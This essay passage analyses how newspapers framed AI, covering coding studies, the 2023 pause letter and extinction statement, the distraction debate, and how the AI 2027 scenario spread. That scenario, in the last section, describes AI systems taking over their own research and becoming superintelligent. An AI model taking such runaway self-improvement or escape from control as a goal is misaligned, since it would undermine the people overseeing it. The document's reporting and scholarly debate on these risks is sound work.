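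Nguyen and Hekman found that the coverage became more critical over time. The group of articles on governance grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of all the articles mentioned at least one of four risks (biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation), and biased data came up most often. The two general newspapers were slightly more negative than *Wired* and Gizmodo.

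Nguyen and Hekman mapped the people who write news about AI rather than the people quoted in it. They counted 1,098 authors, a few of whom dominated the coverage. Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for *Wired* and the *New York Times*. If a writer that prolific trusts a particular laboratory or professor, readers will hear from them repeatedly, and a count of outlets would not show why.

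In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources had published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI. The researchers searched those for phrases they took as signs of four frames: a competition between countries or companies, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, matched any of them. Competition was the most common frame, with 1,702 occurrences. The killer robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when campaigners against autonomous weapons were active, and the gold rush frame peaked in 2018.

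These articles mentioned political leaders and heads of technology companies most often, well ahead of academics. Donald Trump was mentioned most in stories about competition and about work, and Elon Musk in stories about killer robots. Being mentioned is not the same as being quoted, since reporters can name Musk in order to disagree with him.

PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases for a fee, is the largest source, with 671 of the 3,540 occurrences of the four frames. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, bring the total to 924, or 26 percent. The three account for 301 of the 670 occurrences of the gold-rush frame, or 45 percent. Nearly half of what looks like press excitement about AI riches therefore comes from press releases that organisations wrote about themselves. This is good evidence that industry supplies much of the text in circulation, but it does not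 show what journalists did with it.

### Cautious newspapers

Newer work has challenged the idea that journalists simply pass on the hype. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles about AI from the *New York Times* (60), the *Washington Post* (48) and the *Wall Street Journal* (100). Three trained graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including whether it emphasized benefits or drawbacks, whether it used grandiose language, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product discussed. University researchers developing the product counted as having a stake, as did its sellers.

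Most articles contained no hype. Grandiose claims, when they appeared, were usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Language of disappointment was more common, as in a *New York Times* piece about how little had come of the grand plans for IBM's Watson. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Much of that small lead comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample and was by far the most positive of the three papers. If each paper were weighted equally, the figures would be about 42 and 40 percent.

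Tone varied sharply with the people cited:

| Who the article cites | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Quoting a critic may make an article more critical, but the tone may also determine the sources, since a reporter planning a positive article about a new product may see no reason to call a critic. The last row includes articles that cite nobody. Some of those are presumably opinion columns, which people often write because they object to something. Journalists also supplied their own criticism. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38 percent of those in the *New York Times* still focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7 percent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

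These findings on who gets quoted are close to those of the 2018 British study. People from companies or business appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, or about three quarters, and activists in 8. The two teams disagree about how journalists used these sources. Newspapers can rely heavily on companies for stories and quotations and still write about them with little enthusiasm.

The paper came out in January 2026, but the articles it covers for tone date from July 2021 to June 2022, a quiet period that ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues also counted the AI articles the three newspapers published up to 2024 and found a steep rise in 2023, but they didn't code the later articles for tone. They suggest that "doomsday hype", meaning high expectations of AI combined with predictions of catastrophe, grew after ChatGPT.

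João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023, a period that includes the arrival of ChatGPT. According to the University of Manchester's account, *Less hype, more drama*, they found what they call "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that the newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. In the coverage, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggled over it like characters in a play. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The account gives no percentages, so readers can't tell from it how common these themes were.

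Magalhães still criticised journalists, saying that by presenting AI as inevitable they "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech", and that they should have given more room to people who call for radical resistance. In Entman's terms, presenting AI as inevitable limits the remedies a story can suggest. An article may describe the dangers of AI at length, but if it treats the technology as coming regardless, the only sensible responses are to prepare for it or steer it, not to refuse it. Coders who look for praise and enthusiasm will miss this. Goode had similarly complained that the idea of the singularity makes the future sound settled. Magalhães's claim that journalists served Big Tech is an inference from the text of their articles, though, and a reporter might answer that companies were in fact putting AI into everything and that a newspaper had to describe it.

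### One article, five verdicts

An invented example shows how much the coding rules can affect a result. Suppose a company called Halden launches software that drafts hospital discharge letters, and a newspaper runs a ten-paragraph story on the launch. In the first four paragraphs, Halden's chief executive hails an "AI revolution" and says the singularity will soon end disease, its chief scientist explains how the product works, and a hospital manager who has bought it praises it. The other six paragraphs are more critical. A doctor describes a letter with the wrong dose in it, a university researcher points out that nobody independent has tested the product, and the reporter tries it and finds two more mistakes.

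Suppose workers using the five-point scale give each of the first four paragraphs a 4 and each of the last six a 2. The average is 2.8, which is slightly pessimistic. But three of the critical paragraphs say "the software" and never "AI", so Fast and Horvitz's filter would discard them. The remaining seven paragraphs average 3.1, which would make the article slightly optimistic.

| Coding rules | What they pick up | Verdict |
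|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | A product launch; two of the five sources work for the company | Pegged to industry |
| Vicsek and colleagues | People with a stake and others; most of the space goes to faults | Mainly costs, with a sentence of hype |
| Fast and Horvitz | Seven paragraphs that average 3.1 | Optimistic, with a hopeful singularity |
| Nguyen and Hekman | "Hospital", "medical", "patient" | Healthcare |
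| Imbrie and colleagues | "AI revolution" | Economic gold rush |

All five verdicts follow from the rules. Someone who thinks companies run the press could cite the first, and Halden's press officer could complain about the second. The hospital manager is hard to classify under any scheme, because a customer doesn't work for the company but has a reason to defend the purchase. No row would change even if Halden had a contract to pay the newspaper.

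The article also shows why peg and tone should be recorded in separate columns. The reporter was tough on the product, but the paper covered discharge letters that day because Halden chose to launch it. If a hospital had quietly stopped using such software, there would have been no launch to report or spokesman to quote, and the paper quite possibly would not have run a story.

### What general AI news reveals about the singularity

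Of those five schemes, only Fast and Horvitz's would record that Halden's chief executive had mentioned the singularity. Most researchers select articles by searching for "artificial intelligence" and then study topics that come up often enough to count, which the singularity usually doesn't. Searching for "singularity" is also unreliable, because it returns articles about black holes and Singularity University and misses many that discuss the idea as "superintelligence" or "AGI".

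Broad categories can hide coverage of the singularity altogether. Imbrie and colleagues included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" among their search terms for killer robots, along with "laws of war". An article about Good's runaway machine that used either of the first two phrases would count as one about weapons. Nguyen and Hekman's software produced no group for the singularity, and articles about it probably ended up in "Robots in Culture", whose typical words include "fiction" and "novel". Loss of control wasn't one of their four risks either.

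The studies support the view that the singularity was a marginal subject in mainstream news about AI before ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues found that "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from their 208 articles, and that those that used the terms usually criticized the ideas as unrealistic. Only a few articles raised a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The articles mostly presented AI as an ordinary product with ordinary faults. They don't support the claim that the American press promoted the singularity in those years.

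The finding that a third of sources come from industry may not apply to singularity stories, because it describes British news that was usually prompted by a product or company announcement. Singularity stories have mostly had other prompts, which authors, campaigners or academics can provide. In the features by Vance and Grossman, people on Kurzweil's side heavily outnumbered the critics, which suggests that the imbalance could be worse than in product news. But people still discuss those two articles because they were unusual, so they aren't a representative sample.

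The latest articles that any of these teams examined for content appeared in September 2023, so the studies also don't cover how the press handled executives who announced the singularity in 2026. By then the subject had moved from science fiction and summits into company announcements, which would bring it closer to the kind of news that Brennen and colleagues counted. New counts are needed to show whether reporters treated it with the same deference or with the coolness that Vicsek and colleagues found.

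A better study would begin with articles that discuss the singularity under any of its names. Coders would record which meaning the speaker intended, what prompted the story, who spoke first, and whether a critic got a single sentence or space for a rival explanation of equal length. They would probably have to do this by hand, because a keyword search can't separate Kurzweil's exponential curve of technological progress from Good's idea of machines that design better machines. This would be slow but feasible, since Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles on 40 questions with three students.

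### Whether frames change readers' minds

Researchers often count articles because they expect the articles to affect people, but a count can't show whether they do. Fast and Horvitz used the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion. *The AI stories we tell* (2026), an account of a Reuters Institute event that March, goes further and says that journalists' narratives are "profoundly shaping public understanding".

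Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey to study how members of the public frame AI and whether their use of news predicts that framing. They also looked at science fiction viewing and conversations about technology, since someone who fears a robot uprising may have got the idea from a film. Surveys like this can't easily show the direction of cause. If people who read a lot of technology news are keener on AI, the news may have won them over, or they may read it because they were already keen.

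An experiment can separate the two. Researchers write two versions of an article, give each to a random half of the participants, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, any difference between their answers that is larger than chance would produce must come from the text. One version of the Halden story might open with the chief executive and the other with the doctor, and researchers might ask whether hospitals should need a regulator's approval before using such software. Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem used this design.

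News about AI would probably not produce swings as large as theirs. Newspaper readers already have opinions, skip paragraphs and see other articles that frame the subject differently, and an effect that appears two minutes after reading may be gone a week later. Vicsek and colleagues, drawing on framing research into other subjects, add that education, values and experience of the topic all affect how far a reader accepts a frame.

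Many people have used chatbots and can judge a glowing article against their own experience of a chatbot's mistakes. Nobody has encountered a superintelligence, so readers rely mostly on what others say about it, and framing might influence them more than it does in ordinary AI news. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to run the experiment.

Frames could also matter without changing what the public thinks. Vicsek and colleagues note that reporting in elite newspapers can enter into policymakers' reasoning, so a story that has little effect on most readers might still affect a law. An experiment on ordinary readers would not detect this effect, but it can test claims about public concern. Critics of the 2023 warnings charged that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and researchers have since examined that charge in an experiment.

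## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge of distraction

Famous people had warned the public about AI long before ChatGPT. In October 2014 Elon Musk compared developing it to summoning a demon, and that December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In January 2015 both men signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that asked for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Musk promised the institute, a non-profit less than a year old, $10 million the same month. Neither man ran an AI laboratory at the time. In 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a warning about the technology they were building, and many people were more sceptical of it.

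### The pause letter

The first of the 2023 warnings came in March, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". By the institute's count, 31,810 people signed it.

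The letter had all four parts of Entman's frame. The problem was machines that nobody could reliably control, the cause was the race to build them, the judgement was that racing was reckless, and the remedy was a pause.

One of the best-known scientists to sign was Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's chatbots. He signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. A few signatories ran AI companies. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, which made an image generator. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and registered a competitor, xAI, earlier that March. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, which would have stopped their next models.

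The Musk Foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor, giving about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The magazine repeated a report that several signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute then began checking new signatures.

Headlines presented the letter as Musk's. The South African outlet Daily Maverick reprinted its text under the headline *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), which names only one signatory and counts him as an expert. Reuters' report on the letter's critics, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, gave him the same prominence. A reader who distrusted Musk could dismiss the letter without learning that Bengio had signed it.

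### Twenty-two words

The second warning was a one-sentence statement that offered no remedy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that relies on foundation grants, released it on 30 May: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes the preamble as more than twice as long as the statement. In it, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice their worries about the most severe risks.

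This time the heads of the laboratories signed. CIO Dive listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, among the signatories. It found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google earlier that month so he could speak freely about the dangers.

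The sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but it doesn't say what would cause extinction and commits its signatories to nothing. That probably explains why both Bengio, who wanted a pause, and Altman, who didn't, could sign it. It also meant that an executive like Altman could sign and continue training models.

The organisers and the press attributed the warning to different groups. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has "Top AI Scientists Warn" in its headline and names Hinton and Bengio before the executives. In the *New York Times*, Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) attributed the warning to "industry leaders" who feared the technology they were building. DW's headline referred to executives, and Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote of "industry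 professionals". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

All these labels fit some of the more than 350 signatories. But the choice of label matters, because it is natural to ask what evidence scientists have for a warning and what executives want from it. Editors had a decent reason to emphasize the executives, since a company head saying his product might kill everyone is more unusual, and so bigger news, than a professor saying it. As a result, the academics, who had no product to sell, nearly disappeared from the headlines.

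### The singularity returns to the *New York Times*

Neither the letter nor the statement contains the word "singularity". A reporter made the connection on 11 June, twelve days after the statement. *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here* (Streitfeld, 2023) opened by suggesting that the frenzy over AI might be bringing on the long-awaited moment, but expressed doubt in its second sentence: "Or maybe it's the hype that's out of control." *Time*'s 2011 article, by contrast, did not introduce a critic until most of the way through.

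Writers still mixed several meanings of "singularity". Streitfeld's introduction described it as uniting human and machine, which is Kurzweil's hope, and splitting history into before and after, which is close to Vinge's horizon. The next day Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) defined it as the point at which AI becomes "self-improving and more powerful than humankind", which is Good's idea. Axios added that some believers expected an extinction event and others a merger with machines, and that rewiring humanity deserved discussion "however remote the prospect". Within a fortnight of the statement about extinction, press coverage was presenting extinction as one of several possible outcomes of the singularity.

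### The argument from distraction

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter in a reply published on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but said these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds.

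In reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It says regulators should therefore demand transparency and accountability and prevent exploitative labour practices. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

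The charge of distraction predates the 2023 letter. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, said that stories of superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues. One observed that the thought experiments in popular books make such risks very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean they are the greatest risks.

Put as an argument, the complaint runs like this:

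1. The public, the press and legislators have only so much attention to give.
2. Warnings about speculative dangers such as extinction take some of it away from the harm that AI already does, for example through biased decisions, faked images and misinformation.
3. AI companies prefer the speculative dangers, because rules against them would leave today's products alone.

Critics conclude that the warnings shield AI companies, whether or not the signatories intend this. Their claim about the companies explains why the distraction would persist and who would gain from it, but the warnings could distract people without any company wanting that. If the warnings don't take attention from anything, the companies' preferences matter much less.

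A front page has limited space and a committee hearing has limited time, but the share that goes to AI isn't fixed. ChatGPT increased that share, so stories about extinction and about biased hiring software could both have taken space from other topics, such as cryptocurrency.

The claim about companies is weaker than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the most careful treatment of the distraction argument, points out that companies have usually played risks down, as tobacco and energy firms did. Uuk is not a neutral judge, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, and the comparison is shaky. A tobacco company that admitted the danger would have been admitting that cigarettes already on sale killed people, whereas an AI company that talks about extinction is mostly talking about a system it hasn't built.

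Some executives used the distraction argument themselves, which is better evidence against the claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote two of them but don't draw this conclusion. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios around the time of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Meta gave away models for anyone to run, and rules aimed at catastrophic risks threatened that practice. So some companies found it useful to talk about extinction, and others to call such talk a distraction. Whether the warnings also make money for the firms that issue them is a separate dispute, which broke out again in 2026.

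### Criti-hype

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. The company says its product will transform the world, and the critic agrees but says the change will be terrible. If the product is mediocre, both have misled the public by overstating its effects, and the company has received free advertising. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast with Vinsel, applied the idea to AI.

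In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, LeCun (2023), who worked in the industry, recommended Vinsel's work on criti-hype as an "Excellent paper". He described criti-hype as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a technology while mirroring its promoters' hype. The term was meant to stop critics from helping companies, but a company could also use it against its critics.

In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* discusses, Vinsel scolded progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology in public but study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet, instead of something that is hurting people now. People who fear extinction weren't his main target, and his criticism applies as much to a professor who writes about a hypothetical robot judge as to one who writes about a hypothetical superintelligence.

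The charge is fair when the critic has borrowed the claim from the companies and the claim is inflated. Neither condition is clearly met in this case. Good had raised the prospect of extermination by 1959, when there were no AI companies to borrow it from. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods that the companies use, and didn't have to rely on company publicity to know what those methods could do. A warning that agrees with a company's boast is also correct if the boast is correct, and finding out whether it is requires examining the technology rather than theorizing about the critics.

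### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and tried to explain where the warnings and the promises both come from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology;
- extropianism, an early branch of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the belief that a singularity is coming and is worth working towards;
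- cosmism, in its modern form a vision of expansion into space;
- rationalism, meaning the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres uses this common origin to explain the split between those who want to speed AI up and those who fear it will kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page that introduces the thesis, traces the wish to build AGI to the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement. It says that racism, class prejudice and similar attitudes survive among the people building AGI, and that these people use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. Torres says there that the accelerationists and the effective altruists have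 "more or less identical" visions of the future.

The paper also contains an engineering argument, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises for a general audience in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers test a drug or a bridge against a stated use. A system that is supposed to do everything has no stated use, so nobody can say what tests it would have to pass to count as safe. This argument doesn't depend on claims about eugenics, and it is fairly close to the pause letter, since both are objections to building ever more general systems that nobody can vouch for.

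The historical thesis has drawn heavy criticism. One blogger objected in *Against TESCREALISM* that anyone can discredit any idea by grouping it with bad ones, so the method proves nothing. Ozy Brennan, in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as one. James Hughes, one of the people Vance had interviewed in 2010, co-wrote a piece calling the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory about movements with incompatible tenets. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the thesis highly polemical, and Torres replied that this was in the eye of the beholder.

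Most of the seven labels fit some prominent figures, such as Yudkowsky, whose institute ran the Singularity Summits, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence. So the thesis helps explain who kept the idea of a singularity going through the decades when few others cared. It doesn't explain Hinton and Bengio well, because they came to their worries late, after careers in mainstream computer science. Nor do an idea's disreputable origins make it false. The acronym is still in use. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), an RNS newsletter on religion, took it up after a man threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home.

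### What the signatories answered

When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage several risks at once and don't have to choose between present and future harms. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, denied that Musk helped draft the pause letter or that it was meant to slow Musk's competitors.

The academics could more easily answer the charge of self-interest. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories included philosophers, ethicists, economists, nuclear scientists and climate scientists as well as computer scientists. Most of them had no AI product to promote. The warning even went against the interests of Hinton and Bengio, since it amounted to saying that their life's work might turn out badly. An academic can gain attention or grants from a frightening forecast, but these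 are smaller rewards than the critics had in mind, and the critics can gain them from their own warnings too.

Some scholars see the two kinds of danger as connected rather than competing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does now can make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, two governments may handle a nuclear crisis worse if false stories and faked images leave them unable to trust what they see. On this view, reducing misinformation also helps reduce the risk of extinction, and people who disagree about superintelligence can support the same rules.

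In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* objects that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. That seems right, but it shows only that the subject deserves some space, and the critics were complaining about how much it gets.

### Asking 10,800 people

Hendrycks's answer and the critics' argument imply opposite predictions about how reading about extinction affects people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested these predictions in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't change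 them unnoticed after seeing the results.

Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

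These are the average changes among people who read the extinction headlines:

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12, perhaps chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36, perhaps chance | +0.07, perhaps chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, perhaps chance |

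The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe. If the critics were right about readers, the other three rows should show falls, but only one figure does. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi ran many tests, which makes chance findings likely, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in June. The June result, as calculated from the published figures, is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as May's.

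The impact question also deserves the least trust. In June, participants rated existential harms, immediate harms and AI's benefits as having about the same impact, which is very odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. They may have given a high number to anything that sounded important.

People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and that immediate harm was more likely. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, likewise found that people worried more about lost jobs and damage to mental health and relationships than about extinction. The researchers, two of whom work for an advocacy foundation that wants the public to press for regulation, advise campaigners to talk less about extinction. If they are right, talk of extinction does little to distract the public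 from other issues, because it doesn't hold people's attention well enough.

Supporters of the 2023 warnings put a lot of weight on the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* said that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that worry about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

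Her caution is justified, because the ratings measure concern and the critics were talking about attention. Someone can rate both dangers nine out of ten but can't spend the same hour reading about both. The experiments also can't show what months of coverage do. Participants saw five headlines once, and even the control group had probably read some of the warnings that had filled the news over the previous year.

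### Editors and legislators

The critics worried mainly about people who set agendas, and a survey of the public can't show what those people do. Editors have limited space, legislators have limited time, and foundations have to turn some teams away to fund others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

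Policymakers' actions after the warnings give some indication of whether the warnings distracted from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The UK House of Lords adopted the critics' position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out catastrophe.

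The British government acted differently. Existential risk got much of the emphasis at the summit it held for other governments at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues say that this is normal for an international meeting, as a climate summit also concentrates on the global problem. But diplomats can't spend the same time on two subjects, and the choice of subject followed a spring of extinction warnings. The discussion of the UN compact also raises the question of whose present harms are at stake. Its example is Kenya, where organised misinformation was a problem before chatbots existed. There is little about countries like Kenya in either the Lords' list of immediate risks or the talk of extinction.

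The part of the argument about newsrooms has the least evidence. Researchers could count stories about biased software or surveillance in the months before and after 30 May 2023, but they would first have to decide what counts as distraction. The three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues followed published far more about AI in 2023 than before. The number of stories about bias could therefore have risen while their share of AI coverage fell, in which case the share would support the charge of distraction and the number would count against it.

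## AI 2027: how a scenario by independent forecasters reached the press and the White House

The 2023 statement on extinction made headlines partly because the heads of the big AI laboratories signed it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a long scenario published free on its own website in April 2025, also spread widely, although no company issued it. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by that December.

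Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company. This could have cost him about $2 million in equity, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, but he kept it. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who topped the leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

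The project relies on donations. AI Futures Project (2025) asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million in an appeal on the donation site Manifund. That September it reported a $1.44 million grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. This money arrived after the scenario came out, so it doesn't show who paid for the writing, but it does show how much funding a successful forecast can attract.

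The project names no AI company among its main funders, but its team had some ties to the industry. Kokotajlo still held his OpenAI equity in May 2024. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Jonas Vollmer ran the project's operations and also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic.

### How the research speeds up

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, at first in steps of several months and then month by month from January 2027. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can speed up its own research. The scenario tracks this with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week.

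In AI 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. In March 2027 the company develops an AI that codes better than any person and runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirtyfold. Research is still only four times faster, because experiments need chips and people are still better at choosing which experiments to run. The AI then learns to choose them too. The speedup reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September, when the company makes a year's progress every week. The scenario puts numbers on Good's intelligence explosion, with most of the acceleration coming after AI has surpassed people at coding.

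AI 2027 estimates the pace of progress by judging how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then how much AI would shorten the work. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that the scenario squeezes about a hundred years of human research into a year or so, which works only if every part of the research speeds up by a similar amount. If 5 percent of the work could not go any faster, that part alone would take five years.

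AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* endorses a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once an AI is better than the best human researchers, no task is too hard to automate, so any bottleneck must come from a shortage of chips for experiments. He thought better judgement might get a hundred times more out of the same chips. He extrapolated that figure from the gap between average and excellent researchers, which is weak support for a step the whole scenario depends on.

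### The year in the title

In April 2025 the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but none was confident of it. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, while Lifland gave it the same chance of arriving by 2031.

The most likely year in a forecast can come well before the median year because many things can cause delay. The forecasters gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. A scenario that includes only likely events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so at least one delay is more likely than not.

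In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had shifted to a year later, but they kept the title. Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo has since written that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

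### From a website to the vice president

Kokotajlo and Alexander launched the scenario on the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show popular in the technology industry. When they discussed Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, he told Alexander, "I think you're hyping up a little bit too much." The *New York Times* ran an article, and its technology podcast *Hard Fork* interviewed Kokotajlo, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. On 15 April he and Lifland appeared on the podcast of Lawfare, a site about law and national security (*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, 2025). Within a few weeks, by the project's count, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the Dwarkesh interview. Team members also gave a talk at OpenAI.

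Some of the people who would spread the scenario had already role-played it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team had run more than 30 exercises, each starting from April 2027 in the scenario, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

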